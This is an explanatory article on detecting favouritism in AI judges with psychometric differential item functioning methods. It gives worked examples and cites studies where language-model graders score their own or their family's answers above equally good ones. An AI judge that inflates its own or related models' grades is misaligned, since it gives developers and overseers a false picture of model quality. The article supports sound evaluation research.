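# Detecting biased AI graders with differential item functioning methods

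## How AI graders work and why their scores mix favouritism with quality

An AI judge is a language model that grades answers. Some judges score one answer at a time, and others read two answers and pick the better one. The answers usually come from other language models, sometimes from people, and quite often from the judge itself or another model from the same developer. A judge may give some of these sources, especially its own model family, more credit than their answers deserve.

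Educational testing has long faced a similar problem. When one group of students does worse than another on an exam question, the question may be unfair to them, or they may know less about the subject. Test designers distinguish these explanations with differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, which compares students of equal ability from different groups. Before applying this method to AI judges, it helps to understand what a judge's grade contains and why the grade alone cannot separate favouritism from quality.

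### Two formats, many uses

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two basic formats for AI graders. In single answer grading, the grader scores one answer, and the score can be pass/fail or a number from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers to a question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The prompt in either format can also include a reference solution, which helps with mathematics.

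Pairwise comparison can require many judgements, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Eight models give 28 pairs per question, and a hundred give 4,950. Single scoring requires fewer judgements, but it can miss small differences between two good answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected single scores to shift more than pairwise results when someone replaces the judge. Some studies combine the two formats. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had each judge score eight medical answers and then rank them from best to worst, and a strict ranking of eight answers contains all 28 pairwise choices.

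People use the grades for more than leaderboards. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, list benchmarking, reward modelling (turning grades into a training signal), self-refinement and the oversight of AI systems. In training, a grade directly changes the model that receives it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a set-up in which a model writes several outputs for one prompt, and the reward for each is its average win rate against the others. Training with this pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a judge that scored each output separately. AI graders also mark human work, such as the students' mathematics solutions in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which are compared with a reference answer and where much depends on partial credit and missing steps.

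### One gap, many explanations

Suppose a judge passes 80% of its own answers and 60% of the answers that other models wrote. The gap is 20 percentage points, but percentages are awkward to add and subtract because they bunch up near 0 and 100. Statisticians therefore work with the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A pass rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.39. A pass rate of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, and ln 1.5 is 0.41. The gap between the two pass rates is therefore 0.98 logits. An increase of the same size would raise a pass rate from 80% to about 91%.

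How much of the 0.98 is favouritism? Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, wrote down the algebra for the pairwise case. They treat the judge's internal score for an answer as roughly its true quality plus a bias, so the chance that the judge picks its own answer depends on the sum of two things, the quality gap between the answers and the judge's bias towards its own. The same reasoning works for pass rates. If, for simplicity, all answers from one source are equally good, then

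quality gap + favouritism = 0.98

This is one equation with two unknowns. The table lists some pairs that satisfy it. The last column shows what a fair judge would do if it were as strict as the real one and so also passed 60% of the other models' answers.

| Quality gap (logits) | Favouritism (logits) | Share of the judge's own answers that a fair judge would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 | 80% |
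| 0.49 | 0.49 | 71% |
| 0 | 0.98 | 60% |
| −0.50 | 1.48 | 48% |
| 1.50 | −0.52 | 87% |

The gap could be all quality or all favouritism. The judge's answers could also be worse than the competition but raised by a large bias, or so much better that they lead even though the judge scores them too low. Every row produces the same rates, 80% and 60%, so grading ten thousand more answers would measure those rates very precisely without showing which row is correct. Pairwise comparison has the same problem, because a judge would pick its own answer 73% of the time under any mix of quality and favouritism that totals 0.98 logits.

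Results from current models show how badly raw win rates can mislead. In the medical study, eight models answered 620 questions from practising clinicians, and then all eight judged the answers. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked Opus first, so this figure alone doesn't show favouritism. Qwen 3.5 122B placed its own answers above only 30.2% of the competing ones, yet it still ranked them higher than the other judges did. All eight models favoured their own answers in this way. Ansari and colleagues point out that anyone who went by wins alone would have called the Qwen judge unbiased.

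Favouritism has been hard to separate from quality for as long as AI models have been used as graders. Zheng and colleagues noticed in 2023 that GPT-4 and Claude-v1 gave themselves higher win rates than human graders gave them. They did not conclude that this was bias, because they had little data and saw no easy way to run a controlled experiment. Rewriting an answer in another model's style tends to change its quality too. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, raise the same problem with most later work, since style and quality are mixed together in generated text. The concern also extends beyond judges favouring their own answers (self-preference). *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies that find judges favouring models from their own family (family preference), and one in which judges favoured models that merely behave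 like them.

### Gold labels, when they exist

A gold label is a grade that everyone accepts as correct, from an answer key or from trusted human experts. Enough gold labels make it possible to separate favouritism from quality. If experts pass 71% of the judge's own answers and 60% of the others, the quality gap is 0.49 logits, and the remaining 0.49 logits of the judge's scoring gap is favouritism. The experts need not be as strict as the judge, since only the gap between the judge's answers and the others matters. Gold labels also help with individual answers. When a judge picks its own wrong solution to a mathematics problem over a rival's correct one, a difference in quality cannot explain the choice.

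Unfortunately, people tend to use AI graders where no answer key exists. Essays, summaries, advice and conversation have no single right answer to check against, and human graders are slow and expensive. The medical study included 13,760 judgments, and its blinded review by physicians was still incomplete when the results came out.

Paying for human grades does not always produce gold labels either. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method as collecting several human ratings of each output and merging them into one. This makes sense if each output has one correct rating, but raters can reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one, or whether a remark is toxic in a given culture. Merging their ratings hides the disagreement without resolving it. In a test of five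 commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the judge ranked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one Guerdan and colleagues selected when they allowed for more than one reasonable rating.

Experts working from a written codebook can disagree as well. Two expert coders independently labelled the same 100 responses for *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users contradict them. Their agreement on what happened to the disputed claim was 0.54 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge and a human coder reached 0.52 on a larger sample. It is hard to say which of the three should be the gold standard.

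One workaround is to have other models supply the gold labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues combined the verdicts of three strong models and found that the result matched human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons. This is cheap and often sensible, but it assumes that the three models do not share the biases of the judge under test.

### Item response theory: inferring what nobody can observe

Without gold labels, an analyst has to infer quality from the grades themselves. Psychologists face the same task with ability, which they can't observe directly, and their main tool is item response theory (IRT). *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) reviews the field. IRT models explain each response by a latent trait of the person, usually written θ (theta), and by properties of the question, or item.

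The simplest is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. Each item has one property, its difficulty b, and the probability of a correct response is

P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

On the logit scale, the formula is logit P = θ − b. If a student has ability θ = 1.5 and a question has difficulty b = 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability is e^1 / (1 + e^1) = 2.718 / 3.718 ≈ 0.73. If the ability equalled the difficulty, the probability would be one half.

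To apply this to grading, let the answer take the place of the student and the judge the place of the question. Then θ is the latent quality of the answer and b is the judge's severity, meaning how strict it is towards all authors alike. Favouritism enters as an extra term that applies only to certain authors:

logit P(pass) = quality − severity + favouritism

In the 80/60 example this gives 1.39 for the judge's own answers and 0.41 for the others, where the favouritism term is zero. Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels severity and leaves the earlier equation, in which the quality gap plus favouritism equals 0.98. Severity therefore cannot explain the 0.98 difference, but the Rasch model alone cannot separate the quality gap from favouritism.

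Because the model subtracts a judge's severity from an answer's quality, adding 2 to the quality of every answer and the severity of every judge leaves every predicted pass rate unchanged. The grades therefore determine how far apart answers and judges lie on the scale, but not where its zero is. Analysts usually set the zero by convention, for instance by making the average of the trait 0. This choice is harmless when ranking students. It matters more when the analyst wants to compare two groups of authors and must decide which judges can serve as a fixed reference for the scale.

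### Discrimination

The Rasch model treats every item as equally sharp. Real questions differ: some separate strong students from weak ones cleanly, while others barely do. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each item:

P(correct) = e^(a(θ − b)) / (1 + e^(a(θ − b)))

When θ − b is 1, the probability of a pass is 0.62 for a discrimination of 0.5, 0.73 for 1, and 0.88 for 2. Small differences in quality change the pass rate a lot when a judge's discrimination is high, but a judge with discrimination near zero passes good and bad answers at almost the same rate.

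The size of a gap also depends on the judge's discrimination, which multiplies the quality difference. If favouritism is zero and the judge's discrimination is 2, a quality difference of 0.49 produces the gap of 0.98. If the discrimination is 0.5, the same gap requires a quality difference of 1.96. Two fair judges can therefore show quite different gaps between the same two authors, and an analyst who assumes that the judges have equal discrimination may mistake the one with higher discrimination for the biased one.

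### Scores from 1 to 5

Many judges give graded scores, for which pass-or-fail formulas are too coarse. Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, developed the extension that most people now use, the graded response model. It treats a five-point scale as a staircase with four steps. Each step has its own threshold, b₂ to b₅, and the chance of reaching score m or higher has the two-parameter form:

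P(score ≥ m) = e^(a(θ − b_m)) / (1 + e^(a(θ − b_m)))

The chance of exactly m is the chance of reaching m minus the chance of reaching the next score up:

P(score = m) = P(score ≥ m) − P(score ≥ m + 1)

Suppose the discrimination is 1, the answer's quality is 0.5, the threshold for a 4 is 0 and the threshold for a 5 is 1.5. The answer then has a 62% chance of at least a 4 and a 27% chance of a 5. The difference, 35%, is the chance of exactly a 4. An item's thresholds must rise with the score, and they all share one discrimination. The same formulas are also used outside exams. In *Optimized questionnaire item selection for tracking the progression of motor symptoms*, Sigfrid, Fackle-Fornius and Miller (2026) fit them to five-level ratings of Parkinson's patients, with the extent of motor disability as the latent trait.

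In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) apply the model to judges. The trait is the quality of the graded answer, while the discrimination and thresholds describe the judge under one wording of its prompt. A strict judge has high thresholds throughout. Thresholds can also capture other patterns, such as a judge giving 4s freely but almost never a 5. However, some judges use only part of the scale, and if a judge never gives a 1 or a 2, the data can't be used to locate its lowest thresholds. Choi and colleagues therefore compare judges by their estimates of answer quality rather than their thresholds.

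### Two assumptions

All the formulas above assume that a single number, θ, captures everything about an answer that affects its grade. That may be close to true for a spelling test. But an answer to a medical question can be accurate yet incomplete, or thorough yet hard to check, and θ has to average over these qualities. The assumption also fails when a judge responds to something that isn't part of quality, such as length, which then acts as a second dimension. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded list-style answers with a rephrased copy of the same list, which added no new information. Two of the three judges they tested, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, preferred the padded answers 91% of the time.

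The other assumption is local independence, which means that, given an answer's quality, the grades from different judges are statistically independent and their probabilities multiply. If one judge passes an answer of this quality with probability 0.73 and another with probability 0.60, both pass it with probability 0.44. Judges from one model family that all favour bullet points, for example, would agree more often than independence predicts. The extra agreement would tend to count as evidence about quality, even though the aim is to detect shared bias. How well the two assumptions hold for language models is an empirical question, and they sometimes fail on benchmarks.

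### What favouritism is not

Favouritism is extra credit that a judge gives to particular authors, beyond what the quality of their answers and the judge's general strictness explain. Three other faults can look like favouritism in raw scores.

A strict judge scores every author lower, so its scores alone can hide favouritism towards its own answers. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a scale from 0 to 5. But it also ranked them above 93.7% of the competition, and more than two places higher than the other judges did. A strict judge that favours its own answers would produce this pattern.

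A judge is randomly inconsistent when it gives the same answer different grades on different occasions, or after a trivial change to the prompt such as a typo. These errors have no direction, so they tend to narrow gaps in pass rates rather than create them. If the judge in the 80/60 example settled a tenth of its grades by coin flip, its pass rates would become 77% and 59%, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 18. Choi and colleagues measure this fault through reliability, the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between answers. At a reliability of 0.7, 30% of the variation is measurement error.

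Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, whoever wrote it. It remains common. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites a test of nine judges in which eight tended to choose option A in pairwise tasks regardless of content. If the judge's own answer always came first, this bias would look like self-preference. The standard remedy is to ask twice, with the order reversed the second time. Chen, Wei and colleagues count a win if both verdicts agree or if one of them is a tie, and a tie if the verdicts contradict each other. Swapping the order does not correct for favouritism, because the answer has the same author in either position.

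## Differential item functioning: comparing groups at equal ability

A test question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when equally able people from two groups have different chances of getting it right. If one school teaches more algebra than another, its students will do better on most algebra questions, and a test that detects this difference is working as it should. A question shows DIF only if students who know the same amount of algebra have different chances of getting it right depending on their school.

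Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, define DIF as a form of statistical dependence. Let Y be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, let θ be ability, and let G be the group. A question is free of DIF if, among people with the same θ, the chance of a correct response does not depend on G:

P(Y = 1 | θ, G) = P(Y = 1 | θ)

The definition also applies to AI judges, with answers again in place of students and the judge under test in place of the question. One group contains answers by the judge's own model family, and the other contains all other answers. The judge shows DIF if it passes its own family's answers more often, or less often, than equally good answers by other authors. Testers call the group they are worried about the focal group and the comparison group the reference group. In the examples below, the focal group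 is the answers by the judge's own family.

### DIF, impact and the raw gap

Impact is a real difference between groups in the trait itself. When a stronger model family writes better answers, that is impact, and a fair judge will reflect it. The pass rate of a group combines impact with any DIF:

P(Y = 1 | G) = ∫ P(Y = 1 | θ, G) f(θ | G) dθ

Here f(θ | G) is the distribution of quality within group G. Impact is a difference between groups in f, and DIF is a difference between groups in P(Y = 1 | θ, G). A group's pass rate is the average of P(Y = 1 | θ, G) over f(θ | G), so a raw gap in pass rates can come from either impact or DIF.

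Wallin and Huang (2026) point out in *Differential Item Functioning* that the absence of a raw gap does not prove that a judge is unbiased either. If answers from the judge's own model family are half a logit worse than those from other models, and the judge gives its family half a logit of extra credit, both groups will pass at the same rate.

Educational testing needed this distinction because groups of students often differ in what schools have taught them. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) still used the older name, "item bias", alongside the new one. The report, written at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test developer, applied to exam questions a method that Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel had published in 1959 for studies of disease. ETS later screened its questions for DIF routinely. According to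 *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003), this screening found, for example, that questions about military matters tend to be harder for women than for men with the same test scores. ETS writers therefore avoid such questions in tests of general skills but keep them in American history tests, which have to cover wars. The neutral name fits this practice because a question can show DIF and still be fair.

### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

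The extra credit that a judge gives its family may be the same for all answers or may depend on how good they are. The two-parameter model can describe both patterns if each group gets its own line on the logit scale:

other authors: logit P = aθ + d

own family: logit P = (a + γ)θ + d + δ

The intercept d is another way of writing severity (it equals −ab in the earlier notation). Subtracting one line from the other gives the advantage of the judge's own family at quality θ, which is δ + γθ. If γ is zero, the advantage is δ at every level of quality, and the DIF is uniform. If γ is not zero, the judge's discrimination differs between the two groups, so the advantage changes with quality and the DIF is non-uniform.

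The table gives pass rates for three invented judges, with a = 1 and d = 0. The judges differ only in how they treat authors from their own family.

| Quality θ | Other authors | Own family, uniform DIF (δ = 0.5, γ = 0) | Own family, lenient on weak answers (δ = 0.5, γ = −0.25) | Own family, crossing lines (δ = 0, γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 18% | 27% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 62% | 62% | 50% |
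| 2 | 88% | 92% | 88% | 95% |

The lenient judge more than doubles the pass rate of its family's worst answers but doesn't raise that of the best ones. The judge with crossing lines passes its family's weak answers less often and its strong answers more often. If the answers are spread evenly around zero, these two effects roughly cancel, and the overall pass rates would reveal neither.

Uniform DIF is constant in logits, but its effect on the pass probability varies with the quality of the answer. Half a logit changes that probability by 6 percentage points for a poor answer, 12 for an average one and 4 for a good one. Wallin and Huang therefore recommend looking at the difference in pass probability across the range of the trait, as well as the coefficient.

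When scores run from 1 to 5, the advantage can also differ from one step of the scale to the next. The answer in the earlier example had a 62% chance of at least a 4 and a 27% chance of a 5. If the judge favours its family by half a logit, but only at the step from 4 to 5, the chance of a 5 rises to 38% while the chance of at least a 4 stays at 62%. An analyst who reduced the scores to "4 or better" would miss this advantage.

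### Mantel-Haenszel on a judge's grades

Nobody can observe θ, so every DIF test needs a substitute for it when matching answers of equal quality. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure uses an observed score, which in an exam is usually the student's total. For a judge, the obvious candidate is the score that the other judges gave to the same answer.

In a hypothetical example, a judge has graded 300 answers, half by models from its own family and half by other authors. An analyst sorts the answers into low, middle and high bands by the other judges' average score.

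| Band | Own family passed | Other authors passed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 of 20 (40%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 1.56 |
| Middle | 30 of 50 (60%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 1.50 |
| High | 72 of 80 (90%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | 1.59 |
| All answers | 110 of 150 (73%) | 66 of 150 (44%) | 3.50 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of a pass for the judge's own family by the odds for other authors. It is (110/40) / (66/84) = 3.5 over all the answers but only about 1.5 within each band, so the overall figure exaggerates any favouritism. Most of the raw gap arises because 80 of the family's 150 answers are in the high band, where nearly everything passes, while 80 of the other 150 are in the low band.

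Mantel-Haenszel combines the bands into one odds ratio. In each band, let A and B be the passes and fails of the judge's own family, C and D the passes and fails of other authors, and N the number of answers. Then

odds ratio = Σ (A × D / N) / Σ (B × C / N)

The low band contributes 8 × 56 / 100 = 4.48 to the numerator and 12 × 24 / 100 = 2.88 to the denominator. The middle band contributes 7.50 and 5.00, and the high band 2.16 and 1.36. The totals are 14.14 and 9.24, so the matched odds ratio is about 1.53, or 0.43 logits. The raw odds ratio is 3.5, or 1.25 logits, so matching removes about two thirds of the gap in logits.

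Could chance explain the rest? The procedure answers this by counting passes. In the low band, 32 of the 100 answers passed, so if the author made no difference the family's 20 answers would have earned 6.4 passes on average. They earned 8. The corresponding figures are 27.5 expected and 30 actual in the middle band, and 71.2 and 72 in the high band. The family's total surplus is 4.9 passes. The Mantel-Haenszel chi-square takes off half a pass as a correction for counting in whole numbers, squares the result and divides by the variance of the count, which is 11.35 here:

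(4.9 − 0.5)² / 11.35 = 1.71

The usual 5% threshold is 3.84, so a surplus of this size could easily be due to chance. Ten times as many answers in the same proportions would give a chi-square of about 21, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation.

Most readers would find an odds ratio of 1.53 hard to interpret. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, report that ETS used Mantel-Haenszel to detect DIF and a simpler method, standardization, to describe it. Standardization takes the pass rate for other authors' answers in each band and applies it to the family's own mix of bands. At those rates, the judge would pass 30% of 20 answers, 50% of 50 and 85% of 80, for a total of 99 out of 150, or 66%. It actually passed 73%, so the matched gap is about 7 percentage points, compared with a raw gap of 29.

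Three bands are rather coarse. Answers near the top of the high band are better than those near the bottom, and the family with the better answers probably has more of them near the top. Finer bands would reduce this problem but leave fewer answers in each one. Allen and Donoghue (1992), in *"Thin" Versus "Thick" in the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure for Detecting DIF*, used simulations to compare matching on every separate total score with matching on wider bands. An analyst with a few hundred graded answers may have little choice but to use wide bands.

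### Grading the size of DIF

With enough data, even trivial DIF becomes statistically significant, so ETS sorts questions into three classes by both the size and the significance of their DIF. ETS measures size on the delta scale, an older scale of question difficulty. One logit equals 2.35 delta units, according to *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, a page for users of the Rasch-model software Winsteps.

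| Class | Rule on the delta scale (ignoring sign) | Size in logits | Odds ratio in favour of the advantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below 1.0, or not significantly different from 0 | Below 0.43 for any sample | Below 1.53 for any sample |
| B | Everything between A and C | At least 0.43 | At least 1.53 |
| C | At least 1.5, and significantly above 1.0 | At least 0.64 | At least 1.89 |

The invented judge's result is almost exactly 1.0, on the border between classes A and B. It belongs in class A because the result is not significant. With ten times the data, it would still be on the border, but the DIF would clearly be real.

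ETS handles a question according to its class. Zieky explains that people assembling a test choose from class A first and turn to B if they run short. They may use a C question only if the test specification requires it, and they must document why and have a second reviewer confirm the need. If ETS finds a C question after students have taken the test but before it reports the scores, people who did not work on the test review the question and remove it from the scoring if it may be unfair.

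The rule for class C is demanding, and *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that it often misses DIF even in large samples. Part of the reason is that when a question's true DIF is exactly 1.5, sampling error will put the estimate below 1.5 about half the time, regardless of sample size. The thresholds also reflect what ETS considered tolerable in one exam question among dozens. An AI judge that decides a whole leaderboard by itself should probably be held to a stricter standard.

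The consequences of DIF also depend on the other judges. Wallin and Huang show that DIF in a total score is the sum of the DIF in its parts, measured as differences in pass probability at equal θ. If one judge on a panel passes a family's answers 10 percentage points too often and another passes them 10 points too rarely, the panel's total is fair to that family on average. If five judges each favor the family by 4 points, they add an average of 0.2 passes to each answer's total, and possibly none of them would stand out if tested alone.

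### Logistic regression

Mantel-Haenszel estimates a single odds ratio for all bands, so it detects uniform DIF well but can miss crossing DIF. If a judge's odds ratio is 0.6 in the low band and 1.7 in the high band, the combined estimate may be close to 1.

Logistic regression can model the change directly. Paek (2009), in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, sets out the method, which Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers introduced in 1990, as three models of increasing detail. T is the matching score, and G is 1 for the focal group and 0 for the reference group:

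Model 0: logit P = β₀ + β₁T

Model 1: logit P = β₀ + β₁T + β₂G

Model 2: logit P = β₀ + β₁T + β₂G + β₃(T × G)

Model 0 predicts the grade from the matching score alone. If adding G in Model 1 improves the fit, there is uniform DIF, and β₂ is its size in logits. If the group-by-score term in Model 2 improves the fit further, the DIF is non-uniform. Suppose T is centred so that 0 is an average answer, β₂ is 0.4 and β₃ is −0.3. Then the judge favours its family by 0.7 logits on answers one unit below average and by 0.1 logits on answers one unit above. In the banded data above, the log odds ratios are 0.44, 0.41 and 0.46, so adding the group-by-score term would barely improve the fit.

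Several tests can assess whether an extra term improves the model's fit. A likelihood-ratio test fits both models and doubles the difference in their log-likelihoods. A Wald test fits only the larger model and compares the new coefficient with its standard error. A score test fits only the smaller model and measures how steeply the likelihood would rise if the new term were added. For uniform DIF, the score test is nearly the same calculation as the Mantel-Haenszel chi-square.

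Paek compared these tests on simulated exams of 41 questions, with 100 to 500 students per group and a focal group half a standard deviation weaker. The likelihood-ratio and score tests consistently performed better than the Wald test, though the differences were small. Walter Hauck and Allan Donner described another problem with the Wald test in 1977: its power can fall as the true effect becomes very large. This could matter for a judge that passes nearly everything from its own model family. Paek also found that testing for one kind of DIF at a time worked better than a combined test for both, provided the analyst tested for the kind that was present.

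### SIBTEST and the problem of noisy matching

Two answers with the same observed score may not be equally good, because the score contains error. This would be harmless if the errors were alike in both groups, but when one group is better on average, the errors bias the comparison in a predictable direction.

Suppose the other judges score answers from 0 to 5. One family's answers average 4.0, everyone else's average 3.0, and the scores have a reliability of 0.7. Take an answer from each group with an observed score of 3.5. The family's answer scored below its group's average, so its score is probably too low, and the best estimate of its true score is 4.0 + 0.7 × (3.5 − 4.0) = 3.65. The other answer scored above its group's average, so its score is probably too high, and the best estimate is 3.0 + 0.7 × (3.5 − 3.0) = 3.35. The analyst has matched the two answers as equals, but the family's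 is on average 0.3 points better. A fair judge would therefore pass the family's answers more often than the answers they are matched with, and would appear to favour the family.

In 1993, Shealy and Stout addressed this problem with the simultaneous item bias test (SIBTEST), in *A Model-Based Standardization Approach that Separates True Bias/DIF from Group Ability Differences*.

1. Divide the judges into those under suspicion and those that will supply the matching score.
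2. Group the answers by matching score and find the average grade that the suspected judges gave each author group at each score.
3. Estimate the true matching score behind each observed score, separately for each group, as in the calculation above.
4. Adjust both groups' average grades to what they would be at a common true score, here 3.5 for the pair of answers with estimates of 3.65 and 3.35.
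5. Average the remaining differences over all scores, weighted by the number of answers at each, and divide by the standard error to test whether the result differs from zero.

The result is on the same scale as the grades, so 0.07 would mean a 7-percentage-point difference in pass rates. An analyst could also test several suspected judges as a group, such as three models from one company, which would help if each model's bias is too small to detect alone.

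*Identification of items that show nonuniform DIF* compared SIBTEST, Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression in 384 simulated conditions and found SIBTEST and logistic regression equally powerful at detecting non-uniform DIF. Positive and negative differences can cancel in the basic version of SIBTEST's average, which might make non-uniform DIF harder to detect with that version.

The correction is likely to matter more for judges than for exams. Paek argued that matching on the raw total did little harm in tests of about 40 questions, where the total is fairly precise. In a panel of eight judges, the matching score for each judge comes from only the other seven, so it can contain a good deal of error even if every judge is fair.

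### Testing inside an item response model

Another option is to compare the groups at equal values of θ, as estimated by the model, instead of at equal observed scores. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* (Zwick, 1989) examines when this is equivalent to Mantel-Haenszel. Under the Rasch model, the total score contains all the information that the responses hold about θ. If no question has DIF, people with equal totals therefore have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whatever their group. The total score loses this property under the two-parameter model, because a correct response to a question with high discrimination gives more information about ability than one to a question with low discrimination, but the total counts them equally.

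A multiple-group item response model estimates each group's quality distribution and each judge's severity and discrimination. The analyst sets the reference group's mean quality to 0 and its variance to 1, then estimates the focal group's mean and variance from the data. At least one anchor, a judge assumed free of DIF, must have the same severity and discrimination for both groups. These constraints put the groups on one scale. Impact then appears as a difference between the group means, and DIF as a difference between groups in the tested judge's severity or discrimination.

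The likelihood-ratio test fits this model twice, once with the judge's parameters equal across groups and once with them free to differ. Suppose the log-likelihood is −1,204.6 with equal parameters and −1,199.1 with free ones. Twice the difference is 11.0, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 5.99 for the two parameters added by freeing severity and discrimination, so the judge shows DIF. The Wald test needs only the model with free parameters. If the intercept for the judge's own family is 0.45 higher with a standard error of 0.20, the statistic is (0.45 / 0.20)² = 5.1, above the threshold of 3.84 for one parameter. When discrimination is equal across groups, e^0.45 = 1.57 is the odds ratio for two equally good answers, one from each group.

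Using θ handles measurement error better than banding and makes full use of judges with different discriminations, but it depends on the model's assumptions. If quality has several dimensions, or judges from one company make correlated errors, this will partly distort the estimate of θ, and answers with the same estimate may differ in quality.

### The matching score has to be fair

None of these methods can be fairer than the scores or anchors it uses for matching. The invented judge ended up in class A because the other judges' bands accounted for most of the raw gap, which is reassuring only if those bands reflect quality.

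Suppose instead that the other judges also favour the family, and that this bias put 20 of its answers in the high band when they belonged in the middle band. Suppose also that the judge under test passed 18 of those 20. Moving them back changes the family's passes to 48 of 70 in the middle band and 54 of 60 in the high band. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio rises from 1.53 to 1.89, and the chi-square rises from 1.7 to 4.4, which is significant. The judge moves from class A to class B, although its grades have not changed.

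The opposite error is just as possible. If the other judges are biased against the family, their scores put its answers in bands that are too low, and a fair judge looks too lenient when it passes them. Leaving the tested judge out of the matching score, as the example does, keeps that judge's bias out of the bands but not the bias of the other judges.

ETS faces the same circularity when it uses a possibly unfair test to look for unfair questions. It runs a preliminary analysis, drops the questions with high DIF from the matching score, and matches the students again. This works if the unfair questions are a minority that stands out from the others. Exam writers have some reason to expect this, since they write and review each question with fairness in mind. AI judges have often been trained on overlapping data, and sometimes on one another's output, so it is much less safe to assume that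 only a few of them are biased towards the same authors.

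## Fitting AI graders into measurement models

A DIF analysis needs a test-taker, an item and a group. In the examples so far, the test-taker has been a graded answer, the item has been a judge, and the group has been the answer's author. Researchers who fit measurement models to AI judges often assign these roles differently, and their choice determines which biases they can find.

| Layout | Test-taker | Item | Groups | Question it answers |
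|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges as items | An answer, or a pair of answers | A judge | Authors | Does this judge treat one author's answers differently from equally good answers by others? |
| Prompt wordings as items | An answer | One wording of a single judge's prompt | Usually none | Do this judge's scores keep their meaning when the prompt changes slightly? |
| Judges as a separate facet | An answer | A criterion in the scoring rubric | Any, including authors | How strict is each judge, and does its strictness depend on the criterion or the group? |

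A measurement model can also treat the AI grader as the test taker. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight models grade students' short science answers and counted each grade as right or wrong against an expert's label. From these results, they estimated each model's grading ability and how hard each student answer was to grade. On the hardest fifth of the answers in one dataset, Gemma 3 12B, the most robust model, agreed with the expert only 16.6% of the time.

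That arrangement requires gold labels and measures grading skill, so favouritism would be easy to miss. A judge that passes too many answers from its own model family would be unusually accurate on the good ones and unusually inaccurate on the bad ones, so its overall ability could look normal.

### Judges as items

This is the layout of the earlier examples, in which the analyst tests whether a judge's severity or discrimination differs between authors.

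Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use this layout for pairwise comparison, with a pair of answers as the test-taker. They obtain the probability p that a judge prefers answer A from the probabilities that the judge assigns to its possible verdicts, and they model it as

logit(p) = a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + error

Here q_i is how strongly the panel as a whole prefers A in pair i, a_j is the discrimination of judge j, and b_j is the judge's general lean towards A. When the judging conditions change, such as when the order of the answers is reversed, δ_c is the effect on the whole panel and κ_jc is the additional effect on judge j. If q is 1, a is 1.5 and b is −0.2, the logit is 1.3 and the judge prefers A with probability 0.79. A change of conditions with δ = −0.3 and κ = −0.4 would reduce this probability to 0.65.

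Ba and colleagues use the model to flag verdicts that a human should check. A pair gets a high risk score if the predicted preference is close to even, if judges are confident in verdicts that the rest of the panel doesn't support, or if the preference depends heavily on the judging conditions. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, the majority vote of 17 judges was wrong for 34% of all pairs and for 20% of the half with the lowest risk scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the figures were 23% and 6%.

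This model has no term for who wrote each answer. The lean b_j is towards whichever answer the dataset lists as A, so it would reflect favouritism only if one author's answers were always listed first. An analyst could add a term for pairs in which exactly one answer comes from the judge's own family. This term would measure how far the judge departs from q_i, which Ba and colleagues describe as the panel's consensus, not the truth. They warn that judges with similar training may agree confidently for the same bad reason, which they call "correlation collapse".

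### Prompt wordings as items

Choi and colleagues study one judge at a time, treating four wordings of its prompt as the items: the original, one with typos in five words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with five verbs or adjectives replaced by synonyms. In the graded response model, each wording has its own discrimination and thresholds, but all four share the same estimates of answer quality.

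The main test is whether a score means the same thing under every wording. For each wording, Choi and colleagues calculate how much estimated quality varies among answers with the same score. They divide the standard deviation of the four results by their mean and treat a ratio of 0.10 or less as consistent. They also require a reliability of at least 0.7.

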